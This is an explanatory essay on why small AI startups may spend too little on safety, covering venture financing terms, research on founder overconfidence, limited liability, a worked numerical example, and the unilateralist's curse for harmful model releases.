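# Founder overconfidence and venture incentives as causes of weak safety spending in AI startups

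## How an AI startup is financed and why its safety spending is in question

A startup is a young company that hopes to grow quickly with a new product. It funds its growth mainly by selling shares to investors, because its sales do not yet cover its costs. Many startups now sell artificial intelligence products that write software, answer customers, draft medical notes or carry out tasks on a user's computer, and a fault in one can hurt people who never bought it. Preventing such harm takes money and time, and a startup has little of either. Whether these companies spend enough on prevention depends on what their founders believe about the risk, what their investors stand to gain, and how much of the damage the company could ever pay for. Any one of these could keep spending low on its own, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

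### Small AI developers and what safety costs them

A small AI developer is a young, privately held company that trains AI models, adapts them or builds products on them, with far less money and staff than leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, is young but too well funded to count as small. It raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). FileAI, a Singapore company that works on data pipelines for AI, fits the definition better. *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists FileAI's $14 million funding round among its examples.

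Safety spending is the money and staff a company commits, and the delays it accepts, to make harm from its product less likely or less severe. It includes testing, monitoring and holding back a release. The specific measures depend on what the company makes.

Some small developers train their own models, usually for a narrow purpose, because the largest general models cost far more than these companies can raise. Their safety spending starts before they have a product. They have to screen the training data, test the finished model for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, protect it from theft, and postpone the release if the tests go badly.

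Other companies take an existing model, under licence or as a free download, and train it further on their own material, such as legal documents or medical records. This training can weaken the original developer's safeguards. These companies therefore cannot rely on the developer's tests alone, and much of their safety spending goes on repeating those tests after each change.

A third kind of company sends its users' requests to a model that a supplier runs, and may never work on the model itself. It builds a chat product or an agent (a program that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, with little supervision) around the answers. Its safety spending goes on limits to what the agent may do, human approval for irreversible steps, and staff who read the logs. In a chat product, it also covers how the company handles children and users in distress. Companies like this have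 become much easier to start. PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private investment, points to cheaper coding and to general models that founders can build on without training their own, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026).

### Where the money comes from

The law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) estimate in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that less than a quarter of one percent of new businesses take venture capital, yet such companies made up 47% of stock market listings between 1995 and 2018.

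AI companies received 61% of venture investment worldwide in 2025, or $258.7 billion out of $427.1 billion, according to the OECD. International Business Times reported a similar share, 64%, for the third quarter of 2026, using a different data provider. Small developers receive only a modest part of this money. Deals of more than $100 million accounted for about 73% of the 2025 total, while the median AI deal was $5 million. Early-stage deals made up just over three quarters of AI deals by number but roughly a quarter by value.

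A venture capital fund is a pool of outside money that buys shares in many startups and earns most of its return from a few of them. Large institutions such as pension funds, mutual funds and university endowments supply nearly all the capital. They are the fund's limited partners and have no say in which startups it backs. The managers, known as the general partner, typically put in about one percent of the capital and make all the decisions.

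Managers collect a yearly fee, customarily around 2% of the fund, and a share of the profits, customarily 20%, called carried interest. On those terms, the managers of a $200 million fund receive about $4 million a year however the investments perform. If the investments eventually bring in $500 million, the profit is $300 million and the managers keep $60 million of it. If the investments bring in $180 million, the managers get only the fee.

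A fund usually gives a startup enough money for the next twelve to twenty-four months, a period founders call their runway, rather than all the money its business plan calls for. The startup then has to raise money again. A seed round pays for a prototype, a Series A for turning the prototype into a product with customers, and a Series B and later rounds for expansion. Several funds usually invest together, with one of them leading. Before each round, founders and investors agree on milestones, and the investors can stop funding the startup if it misses them. Broughman and Wansley cite a median gap of fourteen months between rounds. The definition of safety spending should therefore include delay, because a startup that holds back a release for three months to finish its tests uses up about a fifth of that gap, perhaps without reaching any milestone its investors asked for.

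Investors usually receive preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock. When the company is sold or wound up, preferred shareholders must be paid a set amount, called the liquidation preference, before common shareholders receive anything. This amount most often equals what the investors put in. Preferred stock is usually convertible, so investors can give up the preference and swap their shares for common stock when that pays more.

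Suppose investors have paid $20 million for 20% of a company. If the company is sold for $15 million, they take all of it. If it is sold for $50 million, they use their preference to take $20 million, since a fifth of the price would be only $10 million. The founders and employees share the remaining $30 million. Above $100 million, the investors do better by converting to common stock, and they would receive $400 million from a $2 billion sale. Some investors hold participating preferred stock, a stronger version that pays the preference first and then a share of what is left. In the $50 million sale, it would give them $26 million.

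Investors also gain a say in how the company is run. The fund that leads a round usually appoints a member of the board of directors, and smaller investors may get the right to attend board meetings or see the accounts. The board approves large commercial deals and changes to the business plan, so a decision to postpone a major product could well go to the board. Investors often negotiate vetoes too, such as over a sale of the company below a certain price. According to research that Broughman and Wansley cite, founders still have almost an even chance of controlling the board after the first round of venture money. In most startups, investors gain control later, as new rounds dilute the founders' shares and enlarge the board.

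None of these shares pays much until the exit, when investors can turn them into cash because another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Listings are rare. The American trade association for venture investors, NVCA (2026), counted 49 in 2025, against 859 private companies worth at least $1 billion each. At that pace, listing them all would take seventeen and a half years. Funds normally have to return their partners' money within about a decade, so a sound company that grows slowly and safely may be of little use to them.

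### Three causes of underinvestment

Suppose a developer skips a test, and its AI agent, which manages accounts for a retailer, later exposes the retailer's customer records. Much of the harm falls on the customers, who had no part in the decision to skip the test. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Many of the most important harms are also tail risks, meaning small chances of very large losses. Most companies that run a tail risk never suffer the loss, so they learn little about the risk from their own experience.

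Underinvestment in safety means spending less than the harm avoided would justify. Let a safety measure cost C, let it lower the chance of an accident from p to q, and let the accident do harm H. The measure is worth its cost to society when

(p − q) × H > C.

A company underinvests if it leaves out a measure that passes this test, however large its safety budget. A maker of music software may spend almost nothing on safety and still spend enough, because its product has few ways to cause serious harm. Nobody knows p, q or H with much confidence for a real AI product, so a small safety budget alone does not prove underinvestment.

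There are three separate reasons to expect small AI developers to fall short of this standard.

One cause is that founders may think an accident is less likely or less harmful than it is. If so, they will turn down, in good faith, safety measures that pass the test. Even a founder who owned the whole company and expected to pay for all the damage could make this mistake.

Another explanation is that investors may judge the risk correctly and still gain more from speed than from caution. A fund spreads its money over many companies and depends on one or two large successes, so it can absorb one company's failure more easily than it can make up for a large success lost to delay. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors persuade founders to follow high-risk strategies and offer those who agree job security, early chances to sell shares and help if the company fails. People outside this bargain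 bear part of the risk without compensation.

In that argument, founders are more cautious than their investors because most of their wealth and working life is tied up in a single company, and the argument holds even if they misjudge nothing. So the fact that a startup rushed out a hazardous product is not enough to show that its founders were overconfident. The argument also conflicts with an older academic account, in which investors sit on boards chiefly to monitor founders and keep them from wasting money or taking excessive risks. If the older account fits AI companies better, investors might be part of the remedy for weak safety spending.

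The remaining cause is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages. When an accident does more harm than the company can pay for, the victims or the public bear the excess, and the owners have no financial reason to prevent that part of the harm. A founder with accurate beliefs and no outside investors would have the same incentive to spend too little on safety.

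The causes will often occur together, and a hurried release looks much the same from outside whichever one is responsible, but different things would change the decision in each case. Better information about accidents should change the mind of a founder who underestimates them, but not of an investor who already had the estimate right or an owner who knows that someone else will bear the loss.

### A worked example

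The startup described next and all its numbers are invented. They stay the same throughout so that each cause and remedy can be applied to the same case.

The startup sells an agent that manages customer accounts for other firms. It has just raised $20 million by selling 20% of its shares, as convertible preferred stock with a liquidation preference of $20 million. If a fifth of the company is worth $20 million, the whole is worth $100 million. That value has two parts:

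- $20 million in cash;
- a 4% chance that the company becomes worth $2 billion, which comes to 4% × $2 billion = $80 million.

In the other 96% of cases the business comes to nothing.

There is a 2% chance that the agent causes a serious incident. An incident would cost outsiders $400 million and would end the company. For $2 million the startup could run a safety programme of testing and monitoring that cuts the chance to 0.5%. The programme lowers the probability by 1.5 percentage points, so the expected harm it avoids is

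1.5% × $400 million = $6 million.

The $6 million is three times the programme's cost. Society gains $4 million on balance if the startup runs it, so a startup that declines is underinvesting in safety. The $6 million excludes the loss of the company itself, and including it would strengthen the case for the programme.

The conclusion would hold even if these estimates were somewhat wrong. With the same cut in probability, the programme would pay for itself as long as an incident did more than about $133 million of harm. With harm of $400 million, it would break even if it cut the chance of an incident by only half a percentage point. The programme's value would also be easy to miss from experience. If ten startups identical to this one all skipped the programme, and their risks were independent, there would be an 82% chance that none had an incident.

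The financing in the example is realistic, though somewhat above the ordinary. The average early-stage AI deal in 2025 was $11.8 million, according to the OECD. Investors in the example valued the company at $80 million before their investment, while the median pre-investment valuation for American startups raising a seed round in 2025 was $16 million, according to NVCA. This startup is therefore probably a round or so past its seed stage. There are no comparable data behind the 2% chance or the $400 million of harm. These figures are meant to make the programme clearly worth buying, so that the only open question is who would choose to buy it.

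## How overconfident founders are, by measurement

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured overconfidence among business owners, mostly by asking them whether their business will survive, how fast its sales will grow, and how it compares with its rivals. The answers give an idea of how far founders misjudge their commercial prospects, which they have every reason to judge correctly, and whether they become more accurate with experience. They don't establish whether founders also underrate the harm their products could do.

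### Three kinds of overconfidence

Most researchers follow Moore and Healy's 2008 division of overconfidence into three kinds. Overestimation means expecting a better result than one gets, as when students predict higher exam scores than they earn. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among others, as when most drivers rate themselves above average. Overprecision means being too sure of an estimate, whether or not the estimate is too high. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a survey in which finance chiefs of American companies gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the annual return on the S&P 500. The actual return fell inside those ranges only 33% of the time.

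The startup in the worked example has a 4% chance of becoming worth $2 billion. A founder who puts that chance at 10% overestimates it. Another founder might get the 4% right but overplace the company by believing that equally good startups have only a 1% chance. An overprecise founder might be certain that next year's sales will fall between $3 million and $4 million when anything from $1 million to $8 million is plausible. These errors do not always occur together, and on some tasks people overestimate their own results while ranking themselves too low.

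### What new owners expect

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. All belonged to the National Federation of Independent Business, an association of small firms. About 64% had started their business and 30% had bought it, and half had owned it for a year or less. Retail accounted for 46% of the businesses and services for 19%. Half the owners had put in $20,000 or more, and the median owner worked at least 60 hours a week.

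Respondents rated the odds of "your business succeeding" and of "any business like yours succeeding" from 0 to 10 chances out of 10.

| Odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 or better | 95% of owners | 78% of owners |
| 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Average answer | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |

About 68% of owners thought their own business was more likely to succeed than similar ones, and only 5% thought it was less likely. Among the owners, 183 called their own success certain but gave businesses like theirs an even chance.

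These estimates had little to do with how well prepared the owners were. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, such as having partners, a college education, experience in the trade and more starting capital. Together, these characteristics explained about 1% of the variation in owners' estimates of their own odds. Owners who had been in business for 16 months or more were as optimistic as those who had just started.

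In the earlier research that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. Comparing those rates with the owners' average answer of 8.1 out of 10 probably exaggerates their overconfidence. Businesses sold at a profit count as having changed hands, the survey did not define success or set a time limit, and many of the owners had already survived a first year in which others failed. But these problems don't easily explain why a third of the owners saw no chance of failure.

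The comparison with similar businesses avoids some of these difficulties, because each owner presumably had the same idea of success in mind for both questions. But it has another weakness, which the economists Benoît and Dubra described in 2011. If eight in ten new shops get through their first year without trouble, the owners of those eight all have some evidence that their shop is better than average, so a majority of owners can reasonably rank themselves above average.

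Cooper and colleagues also questioned people who had already committed their savings. The researchers suggest that these owners exaggerated the merits of their choice, as people tend to do after many kinds of decisions. If so, the optimism may have come after the decision to start a business and done little to cause it.

### Confidence and the decision to enter a market

Camerer and Lovallo tried to separate cause from effect in a laboratory experiment published in 1999. Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated it in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* and reported both sets of results. In each round, groups of 12 to 16 people decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight of them. Anyone who stayed out kept $10. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Ranks depended on chance in twelve rounds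 and on performance in a quiz or a set of puzzles in the other twelve, and nobody learned their rank until the end. The same people played both kinds of round, so a taste for gambling should have affected both equally, and any extra entry in the skill rounds would point to confidence in one's own ability.

When chance decided the ranks, entrants as a group earned an average of $16.87 a round. When skill decided them, the group lost $1.56. Each entrant beyond the market's capacity costs the group $10, so the difference equals almost two extra entrants per round. The effect was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill at trivia would affect their pay. Their groups earned $13.96 when ranks depended on chance and lost $13.13 when they depended on skill, a difference of nearly three extra entrants. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that these volunteers forgot that everyone else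 in the room had also signed up because they thought they were good. Participants' forecasts of the number of entrants in each round suggested that most of the excess came from overconfidence and not from failing to foresee how many would enter.

Danková and Servátka could not reproduce the main result. Six of the eight original sessions had included only men, so they recruited 59 men and 59 women in New Zealand. Average group profits were about $29 a round when ranks were random and $26 when they depended on skill, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often overall, mainly because the women among them stayed out more. Staying out was sensible for these women, who did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events. A second experiment, in which participants added numbers, also showed no extra entry. The first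 replication was not an exact copy, and its six quiz sessions alone showed a weak effect in the original direction. Still, the result seems to depend on who takes part and what the task is.

Excess entry may also occur because people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, even if they do not overrate their chances. Grieco and Hogarth proposed this explanation, and their own experiment supported it.

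Overconfidence also depends on how hard the task is. In the first experiment in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2013), 160 people took an easy and a hard ten-question quiz, then chose which to compete on for a cash prize. On the easy quiz they scored 7.0 on average and guessed that they had scored 5.9. On the hard quiz they scored 3.6 and guessed 4.6. Yet on average they ranked themselves slightly too high on the easy quiz and slightly too low on the hard one. Cain and colleagues explain that people know less about others than about themselves, so their guesses about others stay closer to a middling score. On a hard quiz, people therefore overestimate their own score but guess even higher for everyone else.

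Two thirds of participants chose to compete on the easy quiz, where crowding cut their expected winnings to an average of $2.52, against $5.09 for those who chose the hard one. In a second experiment, another 160 people could also choose not to compete. Only 15% did so, while 64% chose the easy quiz and 21% the hard one. Participants' beliefs about their rank, rather than their own score, predicted these choices. Asking people to estimate the competition before choosing made no difference.

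Founders in difficult fields may resemble the people who picked the hard quiz in the first experiment. Those people overestimated their own score by 1.3 questions, but they correctly believed they were about half a question better than the average participant. A founder who enters a hard field may therefore be justified in thinking that most people would do worse, and still overestimate how well they will do themselves.

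If these findings carry over to AI, overplacement should be more common among founders who build on another company's model than among those who train their own, because companies of the first kind have become easy to start. This is an inference from quizzes, although Cain and colleagues also found that more new firms entered American industries that people thought they knew how to run.

### Founders compared with managers and employees

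Founders may be no more overconfident than the people who run established companies. In *Are Entrepreneurs more Optimistic and Overconfident than Managers and Employees?*, Koudstaal, Sloof and Van Praag (2015) compared entrepreneurs, managers and employees in an experiment with 2,058 people. Entrepreneurs were the most optimistic about life in general. But on tests of overconfidence with money at stake, they found no difference between entrepreneurs and managers, and both were more overconfident than employees. The average entrepreneur was also no more optimistic than successful managers.

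Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025), in *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, surveyed 2,404 people, again with money at stake, and likewise found entrepreneurs and managers more optimistic in general outlook than employees. An older comparison, by Busenitz and Barney in 1997, did find entrepreneurs more overprecise than managers, according to Chwolka and Raith (2022) in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*. The newer and larger samples give little reason to think that replacing a founder with a professional manager would by itself bring in someone who judges the odds more accurately.

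### Forecasts checked against results

The surveys and experiments described so far mostly record what people believed at one moment. In a preliminary paper, *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed about 1,000 business owners in Utah for 13 months and compared their forecasts with what happened. The median firm was seven years old, had two employees besides its founder and took in about $15,000 a month. Each month the owners reported their revenue and forecast it for the next four weeks, with upper and lower bounds.

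In the group that received no help, the median owner overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5 percentage points. Compounded over a year, that error comes to about 80%. Owners' 80% confidence ranges were 21 percentage points too narrow. Experience helped very little. Among firms at least seven years old, the median overestimate was still 4 points a month and the ranges were 23 points too narrow.

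Owners who predicted faster growth did tend to see faster growth, so the forecasts had some predictive value. A possible weakness is that the main analysis used an owner's business goal when it differed from the forecast, and owners may set goals high on purpose. Yang and colleagues report that their results hold for other types of forecast and when owners receive a bonus for accuracy.

Poor memory was part of the problem. When Yang and colleagues asked owners how far off their last forecast had been, the median answer was zero. They therefore gave a second, randomly chosen group a monthly reminder of the actual error, but this made almost no difference to the next forecast. Owners who saw their errors could still stay confident by blaming outside events. Among owners who received reminders, those who blamed outside events in months when the typical firm in their industry had beaten its forecast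 also overestimated most. There was no such link in the group without reminders.

A third group received the reminders and a set of questions prompting them to treat their plans as hypotheses. Owners wrote down what would have to be true for a plan to work and how they could check it, and a month later reported whether they had checked. One furniture maker worried about weak demand tried advertising, discounts and a cheaper product line in turn, and found that the cheaper line sold consistently well. Access to the questions reduced overprecision by about 15%. It also increased overestimation, possibly because the first questions encouraged owners to dwell on what was unusual about their idea. But owners who tested their hypotheses more seriously overestimated less.

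### Why starting a long shot can be reasonable

*Entrepreneurial overconfidence and firm survival* (2017) studied American companies founded in 2004. It classed a founder as overconfident if the founder claimed a competitive advantage while the company earned less on its assets than the industry median. These companies were less likely to fail than the others, but the classification may have included some founders whose advantage was real and had yet to bring in profits. By contrast, Chwolka and Raith cite work by Koellinger and colleagues, based on survey data from 18 countries, in which greater self-confidence went with lower chances of survival.

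High failure rates are also weak evidence of overconfidence. The business in the worked example ends up worth nothing in 96% of cases, but its 4% chance of a $2 billion success has an expected value of $80 million. A venture that looks like a losing bet can also be worth starting if the founder can find out cheaply whether to continue. Chwolka and Raith model this possibility formally, and a small example based on the same idea shows how it works.

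Imagine 100 founders, each with an idea that has a 10% chance of success. Success brings a net gain of $10 million and failure a loss of $2 million. A founder who had to commit everything at the outset would expect to lose money:

10% × $10 million − 90% × $2 million = −$0.8 million.

Now suppose each founder first builds a prototype for $100,000, which gives a good sign for 80% of the ideas that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. Eight of the ten good ideas and 18 of the 90 bad ones pass, and the other 74 founders stop. The 26 who continue make a total of 8 × $10 million − 18 × $2 million = $44 million. The 100 prototypes cost $10 million, so the whole group is $34 million ahead, or $340,000 per founder.

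Only eight of the 100 founders succeed, although none has misjudged anything. The 26 who carry on would correctly put their chances at 8 in 26, or about 31%. An outsider who knew only that one such idea in ten succeeds would think them overconfident. Venture funding in rounds suits this kind of experiment.

The argument explains why so many ventures fail and why a particular founder may sound too sure, but not why founders as a group would be too optimistic. The 26 founders in the illustration are right on average, whereas the Utah owners were not, and Yang and colleagues still found overestimation after allowing for information that only the owners had. Selection is one likely reason. When many people make honest but imperfect estimates of their chances, those who guess too high are more likely to go ahead, so founders could be too optimistic as a group without being unusual people.

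The option to stop is also worth less to a founder who ignores bad news. *Failing to Learn from Failure*, by Amore, Garofalo and Martin-Sanchez, combines a laboratory experiment on 205 entrepreneurs with data from their firms. After negative feedback on a task, the more optimistic entrepreneurs were less likely to revise their expectations, and revised them by less. Entrepreneurs who did revise downward got more innovation out of their research spending, according to *Optimists Are the Salt of the Earth*, from the researchers' university, Bocconi. These are correlations, so optimism may not have caused the difference.

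Overconfidence can also make people stop too early. Deck and Bregu (2025) argue in *The Discouraging Effect of Overconfidence* that someone sure of their own ability may take a failure as proof that the goal is impossible. Their laboratory results broadly fitted the theory, although participants were generally too reluctant to try again.

Founders can learn to stop at a better moment. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) pooled four randomised trials with 759 firms and found that teaching founders to state and test the assumptions behind their ideas improved their decisions about which ideas to drop. Together with the Utah results, this suggests that founders benefit more from testing their own assumptions than from hearing that they were wrong before.

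### What carries over to AI founders

Few of these measurements come from venture-backed or technology companies. Cooper and colleagues studied mostly shops and service firms, and the median firm in Utah made no sales online. The closest group is a large sample of internet entrepreneurs studied by Bloom and colleagues in 2022. Yang and colleagues cite that study as finding that reviewing past sales did not improve forecasts there either. Hall and Woodward studied venture-backed companies in 2010 and, according to Chwolka and Raith, concluded that founding one is a poor gamble once risk is taken into account. That result is consistent with overconfidence, but it was inferred from payoffs, and founders might accept poor odds in exchange for independence or interesting work.

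The size of the error among AI founders is therefore unknown. Knowing that small firms overestimate their revenue growth by 5 points a month doesn't tell us how far a founder would misjudge a 4% chance of reaching $2 billion, and a shop owner's idea of success is probably closer to staying open than to reaching that size. Cooper and colleagues also noted that high-technology firms seemed to survive much more often than other new businesses, so the same degree of optimism would be less mistaken in a technology founder.

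The evidence is strongest for overprecision. Small-firm owners and chief financial officers both show it, and Benoît and Dubra state that their argument about reasonable self-ranking does not apply to it. AI founders probably show it too. Overestimation is well supported for small firms but may be weaker in larger ones, since Yang and colleagues cite a survey of large companies that found none on average. Overplacement is the hardest to establish, because owners may have good reasons for ranking themselves highly and the best-known experiment on market entry did not replicate.

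Overestimation and overprecision both lasted for years among the Utah owners, even though they could check a forecast every month. An AI founder waiting to learn whether an unlikely bet has succeeded gets far fewer chances to correct these errors.

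## Whether founders who overrate success also underrate harm

Founders' optimism about sales and survival matters for safety only if it carries over to accidents. The chance of making a fortune and the chance of hurting someone are separate estimates, and a founder can get one wrong and the other right. For commercial optimism to explain weak safety spending, all of the following have to hold:

- The founder overrates the company's commercial prospects.
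- The founder also underrates the chance or the size of an accident.
- The founder does so even when the accident would mainly hurt outsiders.
- The founder spends less on safety as a result.

Surveys and forecasts support the claim about commercial prospects, at least for owners of small firms. The other claims need evidence of their own.

### Optimism about accidents

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein used the term "unrealistic optimism" for people's tendency to expect misfortune to strike others and not themselves. Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship* reviews later research that likewise finds people are optimistic about their own future and more realistic about other people's. Founders therefore probably underrate misfortunes that would happen to them.

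An accident with an AI product is partly an event in the founder's own future, especially if it would end the company, but strangers suffer most of the injury. A founder who thinks of a data leak as a blow to the company may dismiss the risk, while one who thinks of the customers may take it more seriously. We can't tell from Weinstein's finding alone which way of thinking is more common.

A founder can be confident of success and still consistently believe that an accident is possible. An owner who sees an 80% chance of success also accepts a 20% chance of failure, which can include a 2% chance of a serious incident. But a third of the new owners whom Cooper and colleagues surveyed called their success certain, and those owners could not consistently believe in any chance of an accident that would close the business.

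Optimism about profit can make a founder more willing to pay for safety. In the worked example, an incident would end the company, so the safety programme also protects about $1.5 million of the company's $100 million value. That is less than the programme's $2 million cost. A founder who puts the chance of a $2 billion success at 10% instead of 4% would value the company at $220 million and think the programme protects $3.3 million. If this founder judges the accident risk correctly, overconfidence about success is a reason to buy the programme, even without counting the harm to outsiders. Only a mistake about the accident itself would then explain why a founder declines it.

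Overprecision, the best-supported kind of overconfidence, could produce that mistake. Suppose the evidence leaves an 80% chance that the product is fairly safe, with a 0.4% risk of an incident, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, with an 8.4% risk. The overall risk is

80% × 0.4% + 20% × 8.4% = 2%.

An overprecise founder assumes the likelier case and puts the risk at 0.4%. The founder is right about which case is likelier but underestimates the risk by a factor of five, because most of the risk comes from the less likely case. Whether founders reason about accidents this way is unknown, but they would if they were as overprecise about accident risk as small-firm owners are about their sales forecasts.

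### The optimistic founder in the worked example

The programme removes three quarters of the risk, so this founder believes that it would lower the chance of an incident from 0.4% to 0.1%. The harm it appears to avoid is

(0.4% − 0.1%) × $400 million = $1.2 million.

The true figure is $6 million, but the founder's estimate is only $1.2 million. The founder therefore turns down the $2 million programme, and would do so even if the company had to pay all the damages. Adding the value of the company doesn't change the decision, because a founder who also believes in the 10% chance of success would count another $660,000, for a total of $1.86 million.

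Smaller mistakes may not change the decision. A founder who halved both probabilities would estimate that the programme prevents $3 million of harm, and would still buy it. If only harm to outsiders is counted, the founder would have to underrate either the risk or the size of the harm by more than a factor of three before the decision changed.

### Executives' confidence and their companies' safety records

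Research on large companies tests whether leaders who are confident about profit end up doing more harm. The results conflict.

*Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives. The paper traces the effect to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The effect was weaker where unions were strong and corporate governance was effective.

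Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, found that American companies with overconfident chief executives had fewer workplace accidents between 1992 and 2015. They measured confidence by how long executives kept their stock options, which are rights to buy company shares at a fixed price. Executives' wealth already depends heavily on their company, so a cautious one would cash in profitable options as soon as the rules allowed. One who keeps them seems to expect the price to keep rising. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a reduction of 2.1 percentage points in accidents per year. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident executives might neglect safety because they think accidents unlikely. But such executives also overrate the returns on investment, so they spend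 more on research and new equipment, and newer equipment tends to be safer. The effect was larger at companies short of cash or credit, where other executives cut back.

Both effects could be real. A startup is often short of cash, which makes the more reassuring result more likely, but an AI company has little ageing machinery to replace. More spending on growth may only mean more features to test. Long hours and a weak safety culture seem more likely to carry over from factories to software, although neither group of researchers studied startups.

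Evidence on other kinds of harm is just as mixed. The World Economic Forum's *Overconfident bosses don't just look bad, they're worse for society* (2016) reports that overconfident chief executives invested less in social responsibility. Researchers at the University of East Anglia link overconfident finance chiefs to higher penalties for environmental violations. But Das and Saha found lower greenhouse gas emissions under optimistic chief executives in a sample of 1,600 listed American companies, and *Do overconfident CEOs stay out of trouble?* reports that overconfident chief executives are less often involved in employee lawsuits.

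An executive with many stock options may neglect safety because of the pay, without holding any mistaken belief, which further weakens measures of overconfidence based on options. Boards grant options to encourage executives to take risks, and *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (Wowak, 2015) describes research linking option pay to more of these problems.

A leader's sense of danger may also have little to do with confidence in the business. HR Law Canada's *CEOs who experience natural disasters are more likely to lead safer workplaces* (2026) covers a study of more than 500 chief executives of large American companies. Researchers matched where the executives lived between the ages of five and 15 to records of costly natural disasters. Those who had lived through such disasters tended to run safer workplaces.

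### What AI founders say about risk

Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked startup founders about the risks of advanced AI during a week of public alarm about it in September 2026. Their article, *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, reports that cybersecurity concerned the founders most. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said that someone can now exploit a weakness in a computer system within hours. His company uses AI models to look for such weaknesses, partly in place of expensive consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of Town, which makes an AI assistant, said that continuous security monitoring used to cost too much: "Before it wasn't worth it — now it is."

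These founders were not dismissing danger. Greze described a change in the price of safety, and a lower price can lead founders to buy it despite a mistaken belief. The optimistic founder in the worked example would buy the same programme if it cost $1 million. But a break-in also hurts the company itself, so concern about hacking is weak evidence of how founders weigh harm that falls only on outsiders. A few interviews can't show what most founders believe, and founders have commercial reasons to choose their words carefully with reporters.

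### Why the least worried founders go ahead

Founders could estimate the risk of an incident correctly on average and still cause too many incidents. If 20 startups were identical to the one in the worked example, ten founders might put the chance of an incident at 0.4% and ten at 3.6%, which averages to the true 2%. If they all knew that the programme removes three quarters of the risk, the more worried founders would expect it to prevent $10.8 million of harm and would buy it. The others would expect it to prevent $1.2 million and would not. Every founder without the programme would then have underrated the risk, even though the average estimate was correct.

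Selection matters even more when a single release is enough to do the damage, as when a company publishes a model with a dangerous ability for anyone to download. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this kind of situation. In their model, N agents each decide whether to take an action that affects everyone. Its true value to society is V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent and no more likely to be too high than too low. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a given agent wrongly approves a harmful action is

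p = 1 − F(−V*),

and the chance that at least one agent does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each of 20 AI teams independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful release acceptable. The chance that at least one team goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With five teams it would be 41%, and with 50 it would be over 99%. This happens even though no team in the model is selfish or biased, because the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, much as the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overrated the prize.

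The 88% figure is less informative when the 20 teams sell separate products and each can hurt only its own customers. We should then expect two harmful releases out of 20, and adding more teams would not make any one team's release more dangerous.

The figure also depends on each team judging independently and deciding alone. The table varies how the teams decide and keeps the error rate at 10%.

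| How the 20 teams decide | Chance of at least one harmful release |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with independent errors | 88% |
| Each also needs approval from its own independent reviewer, who errs 10% of the time | 18% |
| Half the time all share one judgement, otherwise they judge independently | 49% |
| All always share one judgement | 10% |
| A majority must approve, with independent errors | Less than one in a million |

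The low figure for a majority vote depends on the teams making different mistakes. If they all rely on the same faulty test, a vote will only confirm its result.

Correlated errors make it less likely that any team makes a harmful release, but the average number of harmful releases stays at two. If all 20 teams always share one judgement, none makes a harmful release 90% of the time, and all of them do the other 10%. Small developers may well share mistakes, because many build on the same few models and could use those models to check their work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

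Sharing evidence can correct the mistakes themselves, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend it as a first defence. They note that talking takes time, that the parties may not know of each other, and that they may still disagree afterwards. Sharing is also sometimes dangerous because the information is itself hazardous. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), considers a deliberately arbitrary rule that lets only the tallest person decide. This would bring the 88% down to 10%, because only one person's mistake would count.

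Agents who understand the problem can also reduce it without talking to each other. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that an agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably had doubts. A sensible agent should therefore hesitate even when its own evidence looks good. In one example, 15 agents each have evidence that is right 75% of the time. If they all followed their evidence, a harmful action would almost certainly go ahead. If they consider what the others' inaction would imply, each agent with favourable evidence acts only about 15% of the time, and the chance that a harmful action goes ahead falls to about 43%.

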